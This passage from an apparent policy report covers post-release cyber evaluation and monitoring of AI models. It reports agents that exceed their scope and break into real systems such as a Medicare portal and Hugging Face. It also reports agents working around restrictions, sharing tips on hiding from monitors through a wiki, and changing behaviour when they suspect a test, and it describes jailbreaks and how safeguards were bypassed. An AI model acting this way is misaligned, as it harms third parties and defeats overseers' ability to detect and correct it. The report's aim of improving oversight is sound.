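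Both versions also need the same token budget, counted across all the agents. If the rebuilt scaffold runs ten agents with 10 million tokens each, the original scaffold should get 100 million. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing results over a range of budgets instead of at one limit. This matters here because a scaffold might help only with attacks that take many tokens.

Ten runs of each version would often be too few. If the original scaffold completed the attack in 30% of runs and the rebuilt one in 60%, researchers would need about 42 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At the $85 per run that AISI calculated for Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, the 84 runs would cost about $7,100.

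If the rebuilt scaffold does much better than the original, the original test understated what the model could do. If both scaffolds do equally badly, the campaign may have depended on human help or weak targets. Researchers can add human help and weaker targets one at a time to test this. For GTG-1002, they could let an operator spend ten minutes per run reviewing findings and approving the next step. They could then let the operator correct mistakes too, and measure how much each kind of help adds. For GTG-20006, the range would need working security products, because the original test has none for rebuilt malware to evade.

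The grader should check the state of the simulated network directly. A scaffold that encourages the model to report success could raise its claimed score without helping it complete more steps. Researchers should record false claims of success separately, because they affect how much human checking an attacker would need.

Providers may not have enough evidence to rebuild a scaffold accurately, because stored sessions do not include the scaffold's code, which ran on the attacker's computer. Reconstruction is easier when the attacker used a public framework without modifying it heavily. Before running the evaluation, researchers can check whether the rebuilt scaffold follows a similar sequence of stages to the original campaign and sends requests at a similar rate. A failure to improve the score is weaker evidence than a clear gain, because the reconstruction may lack whatever made the original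 work.

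## Agents that take offensive actions nobody requested

In 2026, AI agents broke into real organizations' systems without being asked to. In a model-initiated offensive action, the user makes a legitimate request, but while working on it the model scans, breaks into or tampers with something outside its scope (the systems and actions the user has permitted). For example, a request to research public spending on medicines does not give an agent permission to open a health department's non-public files.

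Model-initiated attacks differ from misuse, in which the user wants the attack. They are harder to tell apart from misconfigured tests. If evaluators connect a test to the internet by mistake, an agent may attack a real company while believing that the company is part of the exercise. To separate the two cases, analysts can ask whether the action would still have been out of bounds if the agent had been right about its surroundings. An agent that leaves the exercise to steal the answers has exceeded its scope by this standard, but it has only been misled if it attacks what it reasonably takes to be its assigned target.

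In one test, AISI told its agents which simulated networks they could attack and named several systems as off limits. It also gave them live internet access to download tools but, OpenAI notes, did not explicitly tell them how they could use it. AISI found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, spread across 10 of 122 runs. The unclear instructions may have contributed, but they did not make a violation inevitable, because most runs went as intended.

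### Why a classifier of user intent can miss it

A classifier that judges the user's intent would find nothing malicious in a question about spending on medicines. The agent's reasoning may not show any wish to cause harm either. The agent in the July intrusion was looking for answers to its test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the intrusion, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

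The problem is worse in security work, where an attack on the wrong target looks much like the authorized job. Evaluators often turn off cyber classifiers to measure what a model can do, and verified defenders face fewer blocks. As a result, the agents best equipped to attack out-of-scope targets may run with the fewest checks.

Account-level detection can also penalize customers for actions they didn't request. If an agent breaks into a server while fixing a customer's software, a system that counts flags may restrict the customer. For Astra, OpenAI treats malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model as separate dangers, and has a separate monitor for the unauthorized actions.

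### How the 2026 incidents came to light

All four incidents in the table arose in testing, not customer use.

| Incident | Who ran the test | How it came to light | Time before the organization running the test knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Medicare portal, June 18 | OpenAI | OpenAI's review of past agent activity, in August | 6 to 11 weeks |
| Hugging Face, July 11–13 | OpenAI | Hugging Face detected the intrusion | 9 days from the first breach |
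| Three organizations, from April | Anthropic | Anthropic's disclosure on July 30 | At most 4 months |
| Actions on the open internet, found July 28 | AISI | Unusual data transfers from AISI's systems | Start date not public |

In the Medicare case, an agent researching public spending on medicines bypassed access controls on a statistics portal. It read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. OpenAI told the outlet that this happened during an internal evaluation. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and said the information the agent obtained included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

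OpenAI's records must have been detailed enough to reconstruct much of this, but the company discovered it only when reviewing past activity after the Hugging Face intrusion. If this had been customer traffic, OpenAI would normally have deleted the API logs of an unflagged session after 30 days, before that review. OpenAI notified the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the event. The government's systems had not detected the breach either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

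Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the attack. The company contained it and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

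Two days later, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. OpenAI had records of the agents, but responders saw no connection to Hugging Face until July 20, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. Its investigators had records of the attack and had come across the name of an OpenAI server, but they could not identify the attacker.

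OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. On June 27, a tool detected agents scanning the research network and raised an alert. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised them that the run did not need to end. On July 5, after an outage, responders discovered that someone or something had gained administrator control of an internal software server. They rebuilt the server and restarted cyber evaluations on July 7, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

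Anthropic's incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the evaluations were misconfigured and dated back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. According to CyberScoop, the models were trying to solve a challenge, like the agents in the other cases. The four months in the table are an upper limit on how long Anthropic took to detect the incidents, since it may have known about them well before it told the public.

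Once it had an alert, AISI responded fastest, stopping every run and isolating the machines within an hour. It then checked all 122 runs using automated scans and expert review. There were only 19 actions, but the agents took them on the real internet. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, both in one run. That implies violations in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and one of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%).

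Outsiders can sometimes detect such activity without access to a provider's records. According to Fortune (2026), independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had used a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board for about two months. The agents made more than 15,000 edits, some of which contained tips on hacking and on hiding from human monitors.

Agents also overstep in ordinary use, though the documented example is milder. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list as part of carrying out a user's request. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it.

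### Rates in simulations

AISI also measured this behaviour in a simulation. It gave a pre-release version of Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated every tool's response, so the agent could not reach any real system. The Next Web reports that, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

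According to OpenAI, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 29.2% figure may reflect different prompts or a different way of counting. Changing the instructions cut the rate thirtyfold, so none of these figures is a fixed property of the model.

In another test, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second, forbidden way to get the answer in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. Astra therefore looks much safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test but more dangerous in AISI's. OpenAI built its test after the Hugging Face incident and says it did not train Astra specifically for the test. Even so, a model can learn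 to leave the test infrastructure alone and still attack an outside software project.

### Why deployed rates look so much lower

Anthropic's internal monitoring produced far smaller numbers. Anthropic reports workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single model responses) for each of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. It says its monitoring of Opus 5 caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, attempts to access a service illegitimately.

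It would be a mistake to divide 29.2% by 0.01% and conclude that Astra is about 3,000 times as dangerous as Mythos 5.1. AISI chose situations that tempt a model to break the rules, while most everyday work offers little reason to attack anything. AISI counted whole runs, and one run can contain hundreds of completions. A simulation also records everything the agent does, whereas a monitor of real traffic catches only some violations. Leaving aside false flags,

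**flagged share of sessions = share with an opportunity × share of those in which the model acts × monitor's recall**

Suppose one session in 1,000 offers a tempting opportunity to attack, the model takes it 29.2% of the time, and the monitor catches 80% of violations. The monitor would flag about 0.023% of sessions. If each session contained 100 completions and each violation involved only one of them, the monitor would flag about 0.0002% of completions. A model that attacked in nearly a third of tempting situations could therefore have a flag rate far below Anthropic's 0.01%.

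The two measurements also count different things, and a workaround can be much less serious than a supply-chain attack. Anthropic's figures come from internal use, where the tasks and permissions may differ from those of its customers.

### What the telemetry has to contain

To recognise a model-initiated attack, an analyst has to compare what the agent did with what the user allowed, which requires several kinds of record.

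| Record | What it shows | What it leaves unclear alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and results | What the agent tried and whether it worked | Whether a successful login was authorized |
| Network destinations | Whose systems the agent contacted | Whether it downloaded a public file or attacked the server |
| Scope granted | Which targets and actions the user permitted | Whether the agent stayed within them |
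| Whole action sequence | What led up to each step | How work by separate agents fits together |

In the Medicare case, the task called for downloading a file from a statistics portal. The download was suspicious because the portal had first refused access. A detector that scored each download separately would miss this, but one that looked for a refusal followed by access to the same material could find it. Such a detector would also flag a user who corrected a mistyped password, so it would need to know whether the user had supplied new credentials.

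Scope is probably the hardest part to record, because users rarely list every system an agent may access. A developer who asks for a bug fix expects the agent to download software packages but may never say so. A provider could store the targets the user names, the permissions the user grants and each later approval, noting whether it came from a person. In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after only automated messages (27%). A log that labelled those messages as user approval would hide the violation.

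Analysts also have to trace sequences of actions across agents that work separately. Before the Hugging Face breach, one agent found 14 exposed user credentials and posted them where agents in other evaluations could read them. An analyst who examined one run at a time might see an agent use a credential without learning where the credential came from.

Reviewers can focus on sessions in which the assigned task is going badly, although a long session full of failures is weak evidence of an attack. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorized message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents given more reasoning effort also used the board more often.

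OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools. The monitor checks the model's written reasoning as well as its actions, and can stop a task. In ChatGPT or Codex, it may prompt the user to review the action, while a task running through the API stops. OpenAI warns that the monitor may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security.

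Agents' written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI finds that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it writes there. According to OpenAI's tests, many highly destructive actions would still be recognisable from the actions alone, but subtler violations can look like honest mistakes. Complete records of tool calls and destinations therefore matter more.

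### Checking whether models behave differently in tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly identifies as fake, the 29.2% figure overstates the danger. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope.

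One way to check for this is to replay deployment-like tasks, as described earlier. OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new final turn for 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. An automated monitor then rated the severity of the results. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without approval.

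| Result | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tasks flagged at level 3 or above | 34 (0.063%) | 73 (0.135%) |
| Tasks flagged at level 1 or 2 | 13.62% | 19.46% |
| Reasoning that mentioned being evaluated | 9.6% | 2.8% |

The difference in serious flags is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but Astra also mentioned being evaluated more than three times as often as the other model. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model mentioned being evaluated. Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. This makes it less likely that Astra had fewer flags only because it suspected a test, although a model can suspect one without writing it down.

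The replay was also not fully realistic. A judge model mistook replayed Astra sessions for the originals 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it were guessing. Because each model produced only one new turn, the study could miss violations that build up over many turns.

Random replays also contain few situations that give a model a reason to attack. A provider could instead select stored sessions in which a server refused the agent access, replay them from that point with simulated tools, and count how often the model accepts the refusal. This would estimate the middle term in the formula above. OpenAI has a similar test built from artificial workplace tasks that each begin just after the model meets a restriction. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to find a way around the restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran them without the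 system-level controls that might have stopped some attempts.

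## When telemetry should trigger a new evaluation

Replaying old sessions or rebuilding an attacker's scaffold can reveal that a released model is more dangerous than its tests suggested, but someone has to decide to do it. A re-evaluation trigger is a rule that makes this decision in advance by specifying an observation, a threshold, a deadline and a required action. For example, a provider could commit to repeating its cyber range tests within 14 days whenever investigators confirm that ten or more accounts used the model in one week for attacks with little human help.

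A rule for triggering a new evaluation is easy to avoid if it lacks a threshold, a deadline or a required action. Without a threshold, staff can always argue that the latest attacks are not serious enough. Without a deadline, they can agree to new tests and keep postponing them. Without a required action, they may be able to satisfy the rule just by holding a meeting.

A provider's usual responses to an attack do not replace a new evaluation. Suppose an intruder's agent takes over a company's network by itself, although the model failed at similar tasks in every pre-release test. Banning the account stops that intruder, retraining the classifier to recognise similar sessions may stop others who use the same method, and reporting the incident to the authorities lets them warn possible victims. But the provider chose its safeguards and access rules on the assumption that the model could not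 do this, and only a new evaluation can show how wrong that assumption was.

### What frameworks and laws require after release

Most of the relevant rules began as company policies. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes these policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. A rise in attacks by users of an existing model meets neither condition. The policy's capability thresholds cover chemical and biological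 weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic covers cyberattacks in its Frontier Compliance Framework, published to comply with SB 53, under which it assesses models against tiers of capability.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires new testing if a significant change in how the company deploys a model means the existing reports no longer reasonably apply, or if a small update brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability. OpenAI also promises to review its safeguards if it finds "reasonable evidence" that they are not working as expected. The framework treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what users may achieve, which is a good argument for testing again, but it sets no timetable. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another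 version. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews that a model must pass to move from research to internal use and then to public release. These reviews end at public release, so they do not specify when to test a model again afterwards.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties, comes closer to a telemetry trigger. OpenAI will reassess a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for considering the risks acceptable "has been materially undermined". A serious incident or a change in how people use the model could qualify. Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update its reports on its most capable models, but it considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. It may run lighter tests at "trigger points", including when it has reason to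 believe that a model's risks have changed. For each model, it records foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risks might no longer hold, and a provider could include a telemetry threshold in such a record.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such frameworks, including Google DeepMind. The table lists the main company texts alongside the laws and the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to show they comply with the AI Act.

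| Text | What prompts a new assessment or report | Deadline | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Release of a much more capable model | Risk Reports every 3 to 6 months | Whether a model is "significantly" more capable |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Changed deployment, unexpected gains or failing safeguards | None | What counts as "significant" or "reasonable evidence" |
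| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Evidence against the case for accepting the risks | Check every 6 months | Whether the evidence undermines the case "materially" |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Meaningful new capabilities or better performance | None fixed | Whether the change is large enough |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Evidence against the case for accepting the risks, or a serious incident | 6 months for the most capable models; 2 to 15 days for a first incident report | Whether the evidence undermines the case, and where to set trigger points |
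| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Whether an incident qualifies |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours | Whether an incident qualifies |

None of the texts in the table sets a number of flags, bans or confirmed attacks at which a developer must test a released model again. The two state laws have the firmest deadlines, but these are for reporting incidents to the authorities.

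The numerical thresholds in these rules mostly describe harm. OpenAI's legal framework covers risks that include a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A campaign like GTG-1002, with a handful of confirmed intrusions, might fall far below both thresholds and still prove that a test had understated a model's ability.

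### Choosing a number

A provider that wants a numerical trigger has to balance false alarms against delay. Suppose investigators confirm an average of four accounts a week that used a model for largely autonomous attacks. If the accounts are independent of each other, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count when the average is λ. The chance of ten or more is

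**P(X ≥ 10) = 1 − Σₖ e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!, for k = 0 to 9**

If attacks average four a week, the chance of ten or more in a given week is about 0.8%, so an alarm set at ten sounds falsely about once in 123 weeks. If the average doubles to eight, the weekly chance rises to 28%, and the alarm sounds after about 3.5 weeks on average. There is still a 7% chance that it does not sound in the first eight weeks.

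An alarm set at eight would detect the doubling in less than two weeks but give a false alarm about every 20 weeks. Raising the setting to twelve would cut false alarms to one in 21 years but delay detection to nine weeks. The better choice depends on what the alarm triggers. If it triggers the scaffold comparison described earlier, which would cost about $7,100 in model use, false alarms at the lower setting would cost about $19,000 a year plus staff time. A large AI company can easily afford that. If the alarm required suspending the model for every customer, even one false alarm in 123 weeks might be too many.

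The alarm is reliable only while investigators confirm a constant share of attacking accounts. Suppose eight accounts carry out attacks each week and investigators confirm half of them. If a better classifier lets them confirm three-quarters, the usual count rises from four to six, even though the attacks themselves have not changed. Losing access to some of the traffic lowers the count.

| Situation | Usual weekly count | Alarm set at | Weeks between false alarms | Weeks to catch a doubling |
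|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 4 | 10 | 123 | 3.5 |
| Better classifier | 6 | 10 | 12 | 1.3 |
| Better classifier, alarm reset | 6 | 13 | 113 | 2.4 |
| 30% of attacks become unreadable | 2.8 | 10 | About 1,500 | 17 |
| 30% become unreadable, alarm reset | 2.8 | 8 | 123 | 4.9 |

Losing coverage is more dangerous because nobody notices when an alarm fails to sound. If half the attacks became unreadable, a doubling of attacks would only bring the observed count back to four a week, and the provider would wait an average of 123 weeks for an alarm.

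Resetting the alarm solves most of the problem, but the provider first has to learn what count is now normal. If it spends eight weeks collecting counts after an update and attacks rise during those weeks, it will treat the higher level as normal. It can partly avoid this by running the old and new classifiers side by side, as described earlier, and estimating the change in recall directly.

Attackers who open several accounts also break the assumption of independence. Suppose the usual four accounts a week come from an average of one group, with each group opening four at a time. Three groups in one week would then set off the alarm, and this would happen about once in 12 weeks. Where investigators can link accounts to the same operation, they should count operations instead of accounts. They should also record both when an attack happened and when they confirmed it. If confirmation takes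 three weeks, the alarm in the example sounds more than six weeks after attacks double.

A provider needs a second trigger that a single verified case can set off, because a count of cases is a poor way to catch one exceptional attack. If investigators establish that a model broke into a well-protected network without help, after failing at easier tasks in its tests, the provider should not wait for nine more cases before evaluating it again.

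### The suspension of Fable 5

New evidence led to the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, though no published trigger was involved. Anthropic released the model on June 9, and the US government then learned of the Amazon report described earlier, in which researchers had got around the model's safeguards. On June 12, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

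The observation in this case was an outside report of a jailbreak. Nobody had published a threshold for how serious a jailbreak had to be to trigger such an order. The order took effect immediately and restricted access, but did not itself require new tests. During the suspension, Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in the report. Every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much cheaper model.

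Running this comparison before restricting access might have avoided a 19-day suspension. But if the jailbreak had unlocked Fable 5's full abilities, attackers could have used it during the tests. The government had to choose between these risks without an agreed way to judge the report. This account comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

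Telemetry could hardly have settled the matter, because the order came only three days after the release. An alarm based on weekly counts would not yet have had a full week of data. The researchers were also not attackers, so a count of confirmed attacks would not have included them.

The classifier that Anthropic retrained in response interrupts more ordinary coding and debugging, so the retraining also changed how misuse is counted. Flags per session would be higher in July than in Fable 5's first three days even if users had asked for the same things, and three days of launch traffic would be a poor baseline anyway. Any alarm that relied on those flags would have needed resetting when the model returned.

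### A severity scale with a moving baseline

In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Scorers rate a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What scorers assess | What affects the score |
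|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond tools they already have | Highest if it greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | Zero if it works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with language models an attack still requires | Higher if the model does more of the work |
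| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Highest if the technique is already public |

The sum of the four scores determines an initial level, but if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Experts can raise the initial level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak exposed a new critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix was expected soon, or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with another one.

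Adding the axis scores can put very different jailbreaks on the same level, as it does with the risk scores for banned accounts. A technique that scores 4 for capability gain and zero on the other three axes has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four. The first might give a skilled attacker one extremely valuable exploit, while the second gives many people slight help. Experts can raise the first technique's level, but only if they notice the problem.

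Capability gain also depends on when somebody scores the jailbreak. In the earlier Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that finds the flaw today gets CJS-0 because it gives attackers nothing new. This score makes sense for a single jailbreak, but it would be a bad measure of overall danger. If ten public models could write the same working exploits, a jailbreak of any one of them would score low, although attackers would have far more help than before.

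Scorers rate jailbreaks against a baseline of other tools and models, so a rule to retest a model after any CJS-3 jailbreak would trigger fewer retests as rival models improved, even if the model and its jailbreaks stayed the same. Scores from different months are comparable only if each comes with a date and a list of the tools and models in the baseline.

The scale could still support a useful trigger. Anthropic commits to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and is creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Together these provide an observation, a threshold, a deadline and an action, although Anthropic sets no time limit for confirming the severity. But the action is a patch, so Anthropic would need a separate rule requiring it to repeat the tests if a jailbreak revealed a capability its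 evaluators had missed. The scale also leaves out attacks that need no jailbreak, such as an intruder using a verified customer's stolen account.

### How incidents have changed risk assessments

After its models attacked real organizations during tests, Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk (the risk that its models act against people's intentions) from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. Observed behaviour therefore changed a formal assessment, which is the purpose of a trigger.

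The change is hard to interpret, though, because neither rating has a number attached. The same change in rating could mean that the chance of serious harm rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, or from 0.1% to 5%. The Responsible Scaling Policy also does not set the number of incidents that separates one rating from the next, so outsiders cannot tell whether another incident would raise the rating again. The evidence was about what the models do without being asked, so it does not show whether criminals could achieve more with them than the tests of hacking ability had suggested.

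OpenAI has described a more complete response to evidence from internal use. Its staff had given a new model long tasks, and the model took steps that each looked acceptable but led to outcomes nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused internal deployment and built new evaluations from the incidents. It argues that such evaluations should match real deployment in the type and length of the work. Repeating a test made of short tasks might not have revealed the problem.

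OpenAI acted fastest when the evidence came from tests. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company concluded on August 6, from a few days of evaluations, that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, which it had not yet released. It announced this the next day and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. The Preparedness Framework already defined "Critical" and tied it to stronger safeguards, so staff did not have to set a threshold under pressure. No comparable definition existed for evidence from deployed use.

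In practice, companies combine evidence from incidents with test results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the Hugging Face incident and the early Astra results as reasons for urgent work on monitoring, alignment and containment.

### Fixed numbers, expert judgement and the calendar

The main advantage of a fixed threshold is that staff cannot reinterpret it when new tests would be inconvenient. Before the Hugging Face breach, on-call staff at OpenAI advised that an evaluation could continue after its agents had scanned the research network. A rule requiring a halt after any such scan would not have left that decision to them.

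Fixed rules can also produce bad tests. Anthropic's original policy required evaluations every three months. According to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), one round finished three days late, and the extra days let staff improve their elicitation. In October 2024, the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also disclosed that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. A provider could meet every deadline with tests like these and still underestimate what its model can do.

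A company that sets its own threshold may also be tempted to stay below it. If ten confirmed attacks trigger expensive tests and perhaps delay a product, investigators may feel pressure not to confirm the tenth. An outside auditor could reduce this pressure by reviewing a sample of cases that investigators closed without confirming an attack.

Experts can weigh details that a count ignores, such as whether the targets had working defences or whether a person rescued the model when it got stuck. But words like "significantly" and "materially" leave the decision to the company that would have to pay for new tests. A compromise based on the severity scale would oblige the company to begin a light evaluation when the count reached the threshold. Experts could order this evaluation earlier but could not cancel it. They would then judge what the results meant and whether a full evaluation was needed.

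Scheduled tests cover changes that telemetry misses, including attacks in unreadable traffic and attacks that no detector recognises, but they can come late. If an important change happens at a random point in a six-month cycle, the next test is three months away on average, compared with about 3.5 weeks for the alarm in the example. Open-weight models recently trailed closed ones by an estimated four to seven months, so waiting for the next test could use up much of the time defenders have to prepare before open-weight models catch up. A provider should use both methods, because scheduled tests limit how long a problem can go undetected and telemetry can prompt an earlier test.

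Training compute is useful for deciding which new models to test, because the developer knows it before release and an auditor can check it. Even then, predicting a model's capabilities from compute is uncertain. Anthropic's original policy called for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale, to give warning before a larger model became dangerous. The company later acknowledged that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. Training compute cannot trigger a new evaluation after release, because it stays the same while users build better scaffolds and use more tokens.

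The compute customers use to run a model is more informative. The EU Code lists it as one possible way to define a trigger point, along with time, user access and the tools a model can reach. Suppose evaluators allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and the provider promised to retest the model within 30 days if more than 1% of security-related sessions exceeded that budget. The provider would not need to know which of those sessions were attacks. If it could not read the content, billing records would still show which accounts used the most tokens, but not which were doing security work. Most of the long sessions might be harmless, but they would show that customers were using the model under conditions the evaluators had never tested.
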